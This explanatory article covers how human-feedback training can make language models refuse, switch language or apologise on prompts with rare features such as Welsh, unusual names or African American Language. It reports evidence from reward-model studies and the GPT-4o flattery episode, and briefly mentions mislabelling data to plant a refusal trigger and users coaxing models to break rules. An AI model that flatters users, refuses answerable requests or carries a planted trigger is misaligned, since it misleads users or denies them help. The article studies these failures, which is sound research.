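# Learned avoidance of rare inputs in language models trained on human feedback

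## How human feedback changes a model's answers

Learned avoidance of rare inputs is a possible side effect of training a language model on human feedback. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. After building a model from a large body of text, developers usually adjust it using people's judgements of its answers, which makes the kinds of answer people liked more probable and the kinds they disliked less probable. If the disliked answers happen to cluster on prompts with an uncommon property, such as a minority language, a particular name or an odd format, the model can learn to respond differently to the property itself. It then tends to refuse, change language or reply in generalities whenever the property appears, even though nobody objected to the property.

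Whether this happens, and how strongly, depends on the steps between a person's judgement and a change in the model.

### From a prompt to a score

The process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three stages. Developers first fine-tune the raw model on example answers, because a raw model only continues the text it receives. For example, when Lambert gives an untuned Llama 3.1 405B the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies the right name but then continues with an executive order, a treaty on plant breeding and the calendar for 2009. A tuned model of the same size answers in two sentences and stops. In the second stage, developers collect people's judgements and train a reward model to predict them. In the third, they use the reward model's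 scores to adjust the language model. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set this pattern, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 example answers in the first stage, 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 in the third.

Suppose a user asks, in Welsh, how to descale a kettle. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y$ an answer. The model being trained is called the policy, and it can be treated here as a probability distribution over answers, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the billions of numbers that training can change. Four samples from the policy might be a correct answer in Welsh, a Welsh answer with a wrong step, a correct answer in English, and an apology for being unable to help.

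People can judge a model's answers in two ways. In a comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In unary feedback, a rater judges a single answer, for example with a thumbs-down. A comparison gives no information about what the two answers share, including the prompt and its language. A rater who finds both answers to a Welsh prompt poor still has to prefer one. With unary feedback, the rater can give both a thumbs-down, which records two negative ratings for Welsh prompts.

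Commercial models are also trained on unary feedback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The updated model flattered users so noticeably that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI describes the signal as often useful, since "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", but thinks it probably strengthened the shift towards agreeable answers. The button does not record what was wrong with the answer.

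For comparisons, the standard way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The reward model is normally a language model whose output layer is replaced by one that produces a single number. Training adjusts it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ is the rejected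 one.

This formula uses only the differences between scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Comparisons between answers to the kettle question therefore give no direct information about whether answers to Welsh prompts should score high or low as a group. The reward model will still score those answers at some general level, but that level comes from how the network happens to generalise, since no rater set it.

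### From a score to an update

The third stage uses a policy gradient, a rule that changes the parameters in proportion to how good a sampled answer was:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad A(x,y) = r(x,y) - b(x)$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make answer $y$ more probable. The advantage $A$ is the answer's reward minus a baseline $b(x)$, the reward expected for this prompt. The step moves the parameters in that direction if $A$ is positive and in the opposite direction, making the answer less probable, if $A$ is negative.

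Strictly speaking, the rule would work without a baseline. A policy's probabilities always sum to one, so a push of equal strength on every answer cancels out on average, and subtracting $b(x)$ leaves the expected update where it was. What the baseline removes is noise, and in practice there is plenty of it, because each update rests on a handful of sampled answers. It also settles which of those answers count as bad. Here are the four kettle answers with invented scores, whose average is 0.5:

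| Answer | Score | Score minus average | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in Welsh | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| In Welsh, with a wrong step | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| Correct, in English | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| Apology | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |

All four scores are positive, but training still makes two of the answers less likely. If the other answers had scored high enough, training would also have made the English answer less likely, even with the same score of 0.6. A penalised sample is any answer that training makes less likely because a rater rejected it, a rater scored it badly, or it fell below the baseline, so it isn't necessarily a bad answer.

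The penalty is a number that multiplies a gradient, and for the answer with the wrong step it is −1.34. This account doesn't require the model to feel anything, fear another penalty or remember this one. Lambert introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that gets one point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target, and reward and update work the same way there. "Avoidance" likewise means that some answers have become less probable, and others more probable, when the prompt contains a certain feature.

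Penalties are also useful, so developers can't just leave them out. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model with every negative advantage set to zero. Its average performance was 1.3% lower than with ordinary training.

### The pull back towards the starting point

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people, and a policy that chases its scores without limit will find answers that score well and read badly. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before reward training:

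$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts $x$ from the training set $D$ and the policy's answers $y$ to them. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the training objective penalizes this divergence.

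This objective has an exact solution for each prompt:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal policy shifts the reference model's probabilities toward answers with higher reward. For example, suppose the reference model assigned equal probability to the two Welsh kettle answers, which scored 0.8 and 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy would produce the better answer 1.8 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would produce it about 400 times as often. Real training stops well short of the ideal policy, but the formula shows how strongly the result depends on $\beta$.

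The KL penalty also does little to keep an uncommon answer from disappearing, but much more to keep it from taking over. Suppose the reference model apologises in 5% of its replies to the kettle prompt. A policy that never apologises, and divides that 5% among its other answers in proportion to their original probabilities, has a divergence of only about 0.05, compared with 3.0 for a policy that always apologises.

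The strength of the KL penalty varies, and some training runs don't use one. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.04. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) sets it to zero for the reinforcement-learning runs, on the ground that the raw model was a poor reference for policies that had already been through other training. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as developers have moved towards training for reasoning, and that many reasoning projects turn them off.

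### Four methods

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a second network, the value function, which learns to predict the reward still to come at each point in an answer. Different tokens in the same answer can therefore have different advantages. PPO also clips its updates. Once a token's probability has moved in the intended direction by more than a set fraction, often 20%, that token stops contributing to the updates until the next batch of answers. Clipping limits how fast an answer's probability can fall, but it does not limit the total decrease over many batches.

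Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, eight of them in both *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* and *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, and uses the group's average score as the baseline. It subtracts this baseline from each answer's score, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, as in the last column of the table, and applies the resulting advantage to every token of the answer. Because of the division, the advantages would be the same if all the gaps between the kettle scores were ten times smaller. They are all zero only if the scores are identical. A trivial difference within a group can therefore affect training as much as a serious one, so some variants leave out the division.

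Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh answers during training. It works on stored pairs, and it scores an answer by how far the policy has raised its probability relative to the reference model:

$$s(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Training then minimises $-\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)\big)$, which is the Bradley–Terry loss with $s$ in place of the reward model's score. Each step pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, most strongly when the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. The rejected answer is the penalised sample, and it may come from the policy itself or from another model's output in an old dataset. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, both probabilities can fall together. Razin, Malladi and colleagues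 (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the method for unary feedback, where each training example is a single answer labeled desirable or undesirable. Like DPO, KTO scores an answer by the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. It compares this score with a reference point, which is an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the reference model overall. Training pushes the scores of desirable answers above that point and those of undesirable answers below it. Because answers need not be paired, a prompt can appear in the training data with only an undesirable answer.

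### What developers use now

DPO and GRPO are both in current use. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, describes the typical recipe after the first large-scale training as supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, with GRPO widely used for the reinforcement learning. OpenAI also offers DPO as a commercial service, which researchers used to train gpt-4.1-mini for *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026). *WildTrace* does not list KTO, and there seems to be little public evidence of how much developers rely on it.

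By most accounts, OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT with a variant of PPO, and GRPO still uses PPO's clipped update. It is difficult to know from outside how many laboratories still train PPO's separate value network, because the developers of the most complex models have not published their full recipes. Developers that have published recipes describe longer and more varied sequences than InstructGPT's three stages. Lambert (September 2026 edition) describes recipes that train a set of specialist models, largely by reinforcement learning, and then train a single model to reproduce their behavior. Kimi K3 came from nine such specialists, and DeepSeek V4 from more than ten.

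The term "human feedback" has also become looser. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes running GRPO on 30,823 prompts from two collections of human preferences, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, without using the preferences themselves. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each new answer from 1 to 5 against a written rubric, and the researchers rescaled the score to a reward between 0 and 1. The formulas above apply unchanged to such a reward. A systematic error in it would come from the judge model or the rubric, and it could affect an uncommon kind of prompt just as a human rater's error could.

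## What counts as accidental conditioning

A model may give evasive answers about a name, or in a language, for reasons that have nothing to do with where penalties fell in training. Accidental conditioning is the narrower case in which four things are true:

1. The feature is uncommon in the training data.
2. Penalised samples are over-represented on prompts that have the feature.
3. The feature was not the reason for the penalties.
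4. After training, the model evades prompts with the feature even where a good answer was available to it.

Suppose one training prompt in a thousand is in Welsh. Raters reject 70% of the answers to Welsh prompts and 40% of the answers to other prompts, because the model makes more factual errors in Welsh, not because they object to the language. If the trained model then apologises in reply to Welsh questions that it could have answered well, this counts as accidental conditioning. If the developer had told raters to mark down every answer that wasn't in English, the result would not be accidental, because the model would have learned what the developer was teaching it.

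GRPO uses the group's average as the baseline, so the advantages for each prompt add up to zero and training can't push down all the answers to a Welsh prompt at once. It can still push down most of them. If one fluent apology outscores seven clumsy attempts of equal quality, all seven attempts are penalised. For avoidance, "over-represented" should therefore mean that attempts at the task are penalised more often when the feature is present than when it is absent.

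The reason for a penalty can also be unclear. A rater who can't read Welsh might mark an answer down to be safe. The language caused that penalty, although neither the rater nor the developer wanted the model to stop using Welsh. It seems best to count this as accidental too, but the boundary is partly a matter of choice.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the feature under test. The term comes from linguistics, where "bat" and "pat" show that *b* and *p* are distinct sounds in English. To test whether a model avoids an unusual name, a researcher could ask it for a note thanking Siôn for fixing the boiler, and for the same note to Simon. The researcher would sample a hundred answers to each prompt and compare how often they are evasive. Any difference beyond chance comes from the name, since nothing else in the prompt changed.

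The difference need not come from reward training, because the reference model may have handled "Siôn" badly all along. A fair test therefore runs the pair through both models:

$$G = \big[e_\theta(x) - e_\theta(x')\big] - \big[e_{\text{ref}}(x) - e_{\text{ref}}(x')\big]$$

Here $e$ is the share of evasive answers, $x$ is the prompt with the feature and $x'$ is its partner without it. Suppose the trained model evades 40% of the time for Siôn and 4% for Simon, while the reference model's rates are 6% and 3%. Then $G$ is 36 − 3, or 33 percentage points. If the reference model had already evaded 38% of the time for Siôn, $G$ would be only 1 point, and earlier training would probably be the cause.

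The researcher can check whether a good answer was available by grading the reference model's notes. If 80 out of 100 notes to Siôn were good before reward training, and the trained model now evades 40 times out of 100, at least some of the evasions have replaced good notes that the model could write. If a good answer turns up only once in a hundred samples, it is harder to decide whether it counts as available, and there is no obvious cut-off.

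Real pairs seldom differ in only one property. "Siôn" breaks into different tokens from "Simon" and also suggests a nationality, so a researcher needs many names and many tasks to separate the two effects. A Welsh prompt and its English translation differ in nearly every token, so most of the evidence has to come from the comparison with the reference model. Even a perfect pair shows only that the model responds to the feature. To link the response to penalties, a researcher needs the training data or a second training run that spreads the same penalties evenly across prompts.

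### Cases that resemble it

In early 2023, users discovered that ChatGPT could not repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username, and produced the word "distribute" instead. An older GPT-3 model answered similar requests with remarks about not hearing or understanding the user, which looks much like evasion.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, trace such failures to the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Developers usually build it separately from the model, on a smaller collection of text, so its vocabulary can include strings the model almost never sees in training. Land and Bartolo searched for these under-trained tokens in the models' parameters. Each token has an input vector, which represents it in a prompt, and an output vector, which affects how likely the model is to produce it. When these vectors are separate, the input vector of an unseen token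 stays near its small starting value or shrinks towards zero. For models that use one vector for both, they measured how close each token's vector was to those of tokens known to be unused.

Land and Bartolo then took the most suspicious 2% of tokens and prompted each model to repeat them, counting a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1%. They typically confirmed 5–50% of the candidates, or 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. In OLMo, a model with public training data, the measures used to choose candidates closely tracked how often each token had appeared in training. SolidGoldMagikarp was confirmed in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, although all three models use the same tokenizer. Land and Bartolo think this is probably because the training data for GPT-J and Phi-2 had less in common with the text used to build the tokenizer than GPT-2's did.

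Each step of pretraining, the first large-scale training on raw text, also makes a token slightly less likely as output if it is never the right continuation. But nobody penalised answers to prompts that contained SolidGoldMagikarp, and the affected models never learned enough about the token to respond to it well. This is a gap in training, so it falls outside the definition. An investigator could still mistake such a gap for learned avoidance, because Land and Bartolo also found under-trained non-English tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. When a model seems to avoid an uncommon language, it therefore makes sense to check for under-trained tokens first.

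In November 2024, ChatGPT broke off with an error whenever a conversation called for the name "David Mayer". According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), the cause was a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user. One commenter in the LessWrong thread *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* suspected something like SolidGoldMagikarp instead. Several other names had the same effect, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false claims that ChatGPT made about him. None of the names caused errors in OpenAI's Playground, a site for developers, or through its API. An aversion stored in the model's parameters should have appeared there too, if the same model was running.

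OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged the name "David Mayer" by mistake, and the company lifted the block. It did not explain how the tool worked, so the only evidence for a filter is that statement and outside tests. Because both point to a filter, the case is not evidence of accidental conditioning.

For The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), a reporter asked ChatGPT after the repair why it had been unable to produce the name. It replied that it wasn't sure and could normally mention any name. A model can't observe a filter that acts on its output afterwards, and its explanations of its own refusals are generally weak evidence.

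Some refusals are intended. An OpenAI spokesman told The New York Times that ChatGPT may withhold certain information about people to protect their privacy. If a developer trains a model to do this, minimal pairs will show a large but intentional gap between a private person's name and an invented one. The conditioning is accidental only if the refusals spread to something nobody meant to discourage, such as a similar name or a harmless phrase (a refusal trigger).

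The hardest case to classify is a language the model never knew well. If the reference model can't produce one usable Welsh answer in a hundred attempts, an apology withholds nothing from the user and may be the best reply available. But suppose the reference model produces 30 good answers in a hundred, and after reward training the model produces 5 and apologises the rest of the time. Raters may have been right to reject every answer they did, and the model's weakness in Welsh explains those rejections, but it doesn't explain the loss of 25 good answers.

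If someone deliberately mislabels training data so that a model learns to refuse whenever a chosen word appears, the model may behave just as it would after accidental conditioning. But this is sabotage, because the word was the reason for the penalties.

### The comparison with animal conditioning

The word "conditioning" comes from psychology, where several related ideas have rough counterparts in reward training. Punishment is a consequence that makes an act less frequent, much as a negative advantage makes an answer less probable. An animal's behaviour is under stimulus control when it depends on a cue such as a light, and a model's rate of apologies can similarly depend on the language of the prompt. In avoidance learning, an animal acts to prevent something unpleasant. *Some Discriminative Functions of an Incidental Stimulus Adventitiously Associated with Reinforcement* (Cuellar, 1972)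 describes an experiment in which a monkey could press a lever to postpone an electric shock by 20 seconds. An apology is similar to the lever press when it scores better than a failed attempt, because it lets the model avoid the lower score.

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner reported feeding hungry pigeons at regular intervals, often every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed a distinct habit. One turned counter-clockwise about the cage, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. Skinner attributed these habits to coincidence. If a bird happens to be turning when the food arrives, it turns more often, which makes it more likely to be turning when the food next arrives. After the food stopped, one bird that had learned to hop from side to side hopped more than 10,000 times before the habit died out.

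Later experiments cast doubt on this explanation. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, describes how John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag recorded what their pigeons did just before food arrived. For seven sessions, one bird spent over 90% of that time with its head in the feeder. On Skinner's account, this habit should have grown stronger because it reliably coincided with food. Instead, the bird abruptly switched to pecking the wall around the feeder and kept doing so for the next 29 sessions. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, found that four pigeons fed every 15 seconds soon behaved almost identically, bobbing, stepping and bumping along the wall that held the feeder. If the habits had formed by chance, they should have differed from bird to bird. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the behaviour probably came from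 the species' ordinary ways of seeking food.

Skinner's pigeons are therefore weak evidence that coincidence alone can create a habit. Similarly, in a language model, a coincidence in the data may determine which prompts trigger an evasive answer, but the form of that answer depends on what the model was already likely to produce. For example, the reference model could already produce the apology given to the kettle question before any penalty was applied.

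A second pigeon experiment is a closer parallel because the coincidence involved a rare cue. In 1957 W. H. Morse and Skinner trained a pigeon to peck a disc for food that became available at irregular times, about every half hour on average. Once an hour, a blue light shone behind the disc for a few minutes. The light was unrelated to the food, yet in some cases the pecking rate dropped whenever it was on, and in others the rate rose. Morse and Skinner called the drop "a sort of negative sensory superstition" and attributed it to food having happened to arrive relatively seldom while the light was on (quoted in B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Cumulative Record. Chapter 41*, 2024). With so little food and such short periods of light, that could easily happen by chance.

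Cuellar repeated the experiment with two pigeons over 45 sessions. This time, food became available about once a minute, and a red light came on for 30 or 60 seconds every 9 to 15 minutes. Both birds sometimes pecked less during the red light and sometimes more. One bird's response stayed in the same direction for several sessions at a time, while the other's often changed from one presentation of the light to the next. Pecking fell most when the light was new, and Cuellar thinks accidental reinforcement mainly helped maintain that first reaction. The results suggest that an irrelevant cue can control behaviour for a while, but they are weak evidence for lasting avoidance because there were only two birds and neither settled into a stable response.

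The comparison with animal conditioning doesn't extend to fear or any other felt aversion, because reward training works without them. A shock hurts, and some theories of animal avoidance hold that the animal comes to fear the cue and then acts to reduce the fear.

Skinner thought that a pigeon's act was reinforced simply because food followed closely after it, whereas training software attaches each score to the answer that earned it. Any accidental association therefore has to come from the data, for example from which prompts happened to draw bad answers. A pigeon's habit can also fade once the food stops, but a model whose parameters stay fixed in use will keep a habit, such as apologising to Welsh speakers, until someone retrains it.

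### Is it only a spurious correlation?

A sceptic could say that accidental conditioning is just what machine learning calls a spurious correlation, a link in the training data between a feature and an outcome that the feature doesn't cause. An image classifier that has seen cows mainly on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. In the same way, a language model may link Welsh with low scores because the two occurred together in training, and calling this "conditioning" seems to add nothing. There is some support for this objection in psychology, where Steele lists "spurious correlation" as a synonym for the superstition experiment.

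This correctly explains how the link first forms, but the two cases differ afterwards. The classifier's mistakes do not affect which photographs it sees next, whereas in PPO and GRPO the policy generates the answers it is scored on. Once the policy apologises in response to most Welsh prompts, it makes few attempts to answer them that a good score could reinforce.

Cuellar saw the same thing in the pigeons, as Morse and Skinner had before. When a bird stopped pecking in the red light, it didn't collect any food that became available during that time until its first peck after the light went out. Because the bird had stopped pecking, it got no food during the red light, and each time this happened helped keep it from pecking the next time.

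This reply doesn't cover DPO or KTO when they run entirely on stored answers, because the policy then has no influence on its own training data. The sceptic is right about a single run of that kind, and "spurious correlation" is a good name for what happens. The policy does influence its data if the developer releases the model, gathers thumbs-downs on its new answers and trains it again. Welsh speakers who keep receiving apologies might also switch to English, in which case the model's behaviour would change the prompts in the next round as well as the answers.

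## How penalties come to cluster on uncommon prompts

Attempts to answer Welsh prompts can receive a disproportionate share of the penalties in training data even if the developer never asks raters to mark down Welsh. The model may answer those prompts worse, the people who send them may rate more strictly, or testers may have written them to provoke failures. The reward model may also misjudge the answers, or the penalties may be concentrated there by chance.

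When raters judge answers one at a time, thumbs-downs can cluster on a kind of prompt, such as prompts in Welsh. In pairwise comparisons, raters reject half of the answers to every prompt, so penalties can cluster only on a kind of answer. For example, raters might reject the Welsh answer whenever they see it next to an English one. The same is true of GRPO, because it uses a separate baseline for each prompt.

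### Weaker answers

Language models generally do worse in languages with little training text. *mR3* (2025), a paper on multilingual reward models, notes that many language models struggle to reason coherently in these languages and perform far below their level in English, Chinese or Spanish.

The gap is smaller for dialects. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave nine models of up to 12 billion parameters the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. Accuracy was 3.09 percentage points lower in AAL. Scrambling some letters in the standard version, or translating it into another language, lowered accuracy by 0.04 to 1.23 points, so the larger drop in AAL isn't simply due to the text looking unusual.

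If raters penalised every wrong answer and no right ones, a gap of that size would raise the penalty rate from, say, 30% to 33%. A feature would have to occur roughly a thousand times before a difference this small could be distinguished from chance. The difference could be much larger for a language the model barely knows.

Some evidence suggests that users complain mostly about bad answers rather than refusals. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched two large collections of real conversations for signs of dissatisfaction in users' next messages, such as a correction or a rephrased request. Refusals made up less than 3% of the model's replies, whether or not users had complained, and Liu and colleagues concluded that users were mostly reacting to unsatisfactory attempts to answer. However, they used GPT-4o-mini to find the complaints, and it missed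 nearly two-thirds of the turns containing feedback in conversations they had labelled by hand.

Raters are right to give these penalties. One Welsh answer may contain a wrong step, another a mistranslated word and a third an invented place name. The mistakes vary, but all the answers are in Welsh.

### Harsher raters

Two groups of users can also give different ratings to equally good answers. This matters most when a developer trains on ratings from the public, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI believes that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes in the update, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It added that one default personality could not suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million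 weekly users "across every culture and context".

The episode is good evidence that public ratings can help change a large commercial model. It is not evidence that some groups rate more harshly than others, because the fault was a style of answer that users liked too much, and neither statement compares ratings between languages or countries. The closest thing to an example of a harsher group is a popular story, which Ciklopea's *Lost in Translation* repeats, that GPT stopped speaking Croatian because Croatian users downvoted it too often.

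OpenAI's checks before release would probably have missed an effect like that. The company tried each update on a small number of users and looked at aggregate figures, including thumbs ratings. If one user in a thousand writes in Welsh, a trial with 10,000 users would include about ten who do, and their ratings would hardly change the overall figures.

Researchers who study exams and surveys have long had a way to describe strict and lenient raters, called a Rasch model. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies one to people and AI models that judge hate speech. A simple version for thumbs ratings is

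$$\log \frac{P(\text{thumbs-up})}{P(\text{thumbs-down})} = q - s$$

where $q$ is the quality of the answer and $s$ is the severity of the rater. For an answer with $q = 1$, a rater with $s = 0$ gives a thumbs-down 27% of the time, and a rater with $s = 1$ gives one 50% of the time. Most users never press either button, so $s$ also reflects who bothers to. A group whose members rate only when they are annoyed will look severe.

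The ratings determine only $q - s$, the difference between an answer's quality and its rater's strictness. To estimate quality and strictness separately, a researcher needs several raters to judge the same answers. Only people who read Welsh can rate Welsh answers, so weaker answers and stricter raters produce the same data unless some of those raters also rate answers in English.

Severity varies widely where researchers have measured it. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), AI models graded student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human graders, and the strictest averaged 189 points below them. But all the models' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer choosing a judge by correlation would not have noticed the difference in severity.

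The evidence is thinner for people who rate chatbots. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 107 English conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 later messages, 17.8% came right after such a reply. Their best model for predicting dissatisfaction from the reply alone scored 32.0% on a measure where guessing scores 17.8% and perfect prediction scores 100%. The low score fits the idea that satisfaction depends heavily on the user, but the small dataset and small models could also explain it.

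PRISM, a dataset that *PRISM-X* (2026) describes and uses, may allow a better test. It links ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries to detailed profiles of each person, so a researcher could check whether some groups give lower scores on average. But participants rated answers from their own conversations, and other people would have to rate the same answers before a researcher could conclude that a group rates more harshly.

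### Prompts written to make a model fail

Some prompts are in the data because someone was looking for faults. A tester who suspects that a model mishandles Welsh, invented names, or text without vowels will write prompts with that feature and report what goes wrong. If ordinary users rarely send similar prompts, most of the examples with that feature will be failures.

Liu and colleagues studied two collections of conversations that allow a rough comparison. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people test models against each other. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models for everyday tasks in exchange for sharing their conversations. The LMSYS prompts are shorter than WildChat's and include more edge cases and badly defined tasks. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to complaints were of slightly lower quality than a random sample, but there was no such difference in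 WildChat.

That fits the idea that testers' odd prompts attract penalties, but the LMSYS prompts that led to praise were of even lower quality. Many came from people who were trying to talk a model into breaking its rules and thanked it when it complied. Testers' prompts can therefore attract either praise or penalties, depending on what the tester wants.

Safety training shows more clearly how penalties can cluster on uncommon prompts. Suppose testers write hostile prompts about a minority group, and raters rightly prefer a refusal to an answer that insults the group. If the group's name seldom appears in other prompts, a refusal will have beaten an attempted answer in nearly every comparison that mentions the name, even though the raters objected only to the insult.

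Christian, Kirk and colleagues found scores that look like the result of this process in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In one model with 3 billion parameters, "freedom" scored highest and "homosexuals" second lowest, above a fragment of computer code. They also compared the models' rankings with those from a website where visitors rank about 7,500 people, things and ideas. Visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked the term around 6,600th on average.

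Christian and colleagues think the likely cause is that such groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected examples. Hate-speech detectors similarly flag harmless text containing words such as "Muslim". The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is the scores and this comparison, not a count of the training examples. The scores may also come partly from the base models, because reward models built on the same base model tended to rank tokens similarly.

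### Reward models and unfamiliar text

A reward model can also lower the score of a good answer because the text is unlike what it was trained on. The most detailed study of this, *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL). The researchers took RewardBench, a standard set of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer, and removed the programming questions. They converted the remaining 1,843 items to AAL with software that applies rules of grammar and pronunciation. The meaning was supposed to stay the same, so a reward model unaffected by dialect would have picked the better answer equally often in both versions.

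All 17 reward models were less accurate on the African American Language (AAL) version, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one item, a user asks where to have a sick dog put down. One model gave the higher score to a sympathetic answer that suggested seeing a vet, but in the AAL version it favoured a flat refusal. Not all the errors favoured evasion. Another model correctly favoured a refusal to give out a partner's iPhone PIN, but in the AAL version it favoured the answer that gave the number.

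Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the two versions directly, and every model scored the mainstream answers higher on average. The effect sizes ranged from 0.44 to 1.03, where 0.5 conventionally counts as medium and 0.8 as large. Even when the prompt was in AAL, all 17 models scored AAL answers lower than the same answers in mainstream English, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. This result matters most for GRPO, because subtracting the average score of the answers to a prompt doesn't change the gaps between them.

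The software may account for part of this. AAL speakers rated the output of the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets, the preference largely disappeared. Six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the AAL version higher, and two showed no clear difference. But those texts had no prompts and were quite unlike chatbot answers, so they aren't a fair test either. It is also unclear how much users would mind a mainstream reply. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found an AAL chatbot less desirable than one using standard English.

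Newer results are more mixed. Yang kept the answer the same and changed only the dialect of the question. Eight of ten reward models gave different average scores to the two versions, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the task. Algorithm problems scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored higher in AAL. In one family of reward models, standard English scored 0.41 higher when the underlying language model had not been instruction-tuned, but AAL scored 0.19 higher when it had.

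Reward models may even favour less common languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, scored professional translations of the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. On average, the four reward models they tested gave English the lowest scores and put Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew near the top. Languages with less web text tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between amount of text and score. With the same pass mark for every language, one reward model accepted 23% of the English answers to safety questions and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Two larger AI judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same tendency.

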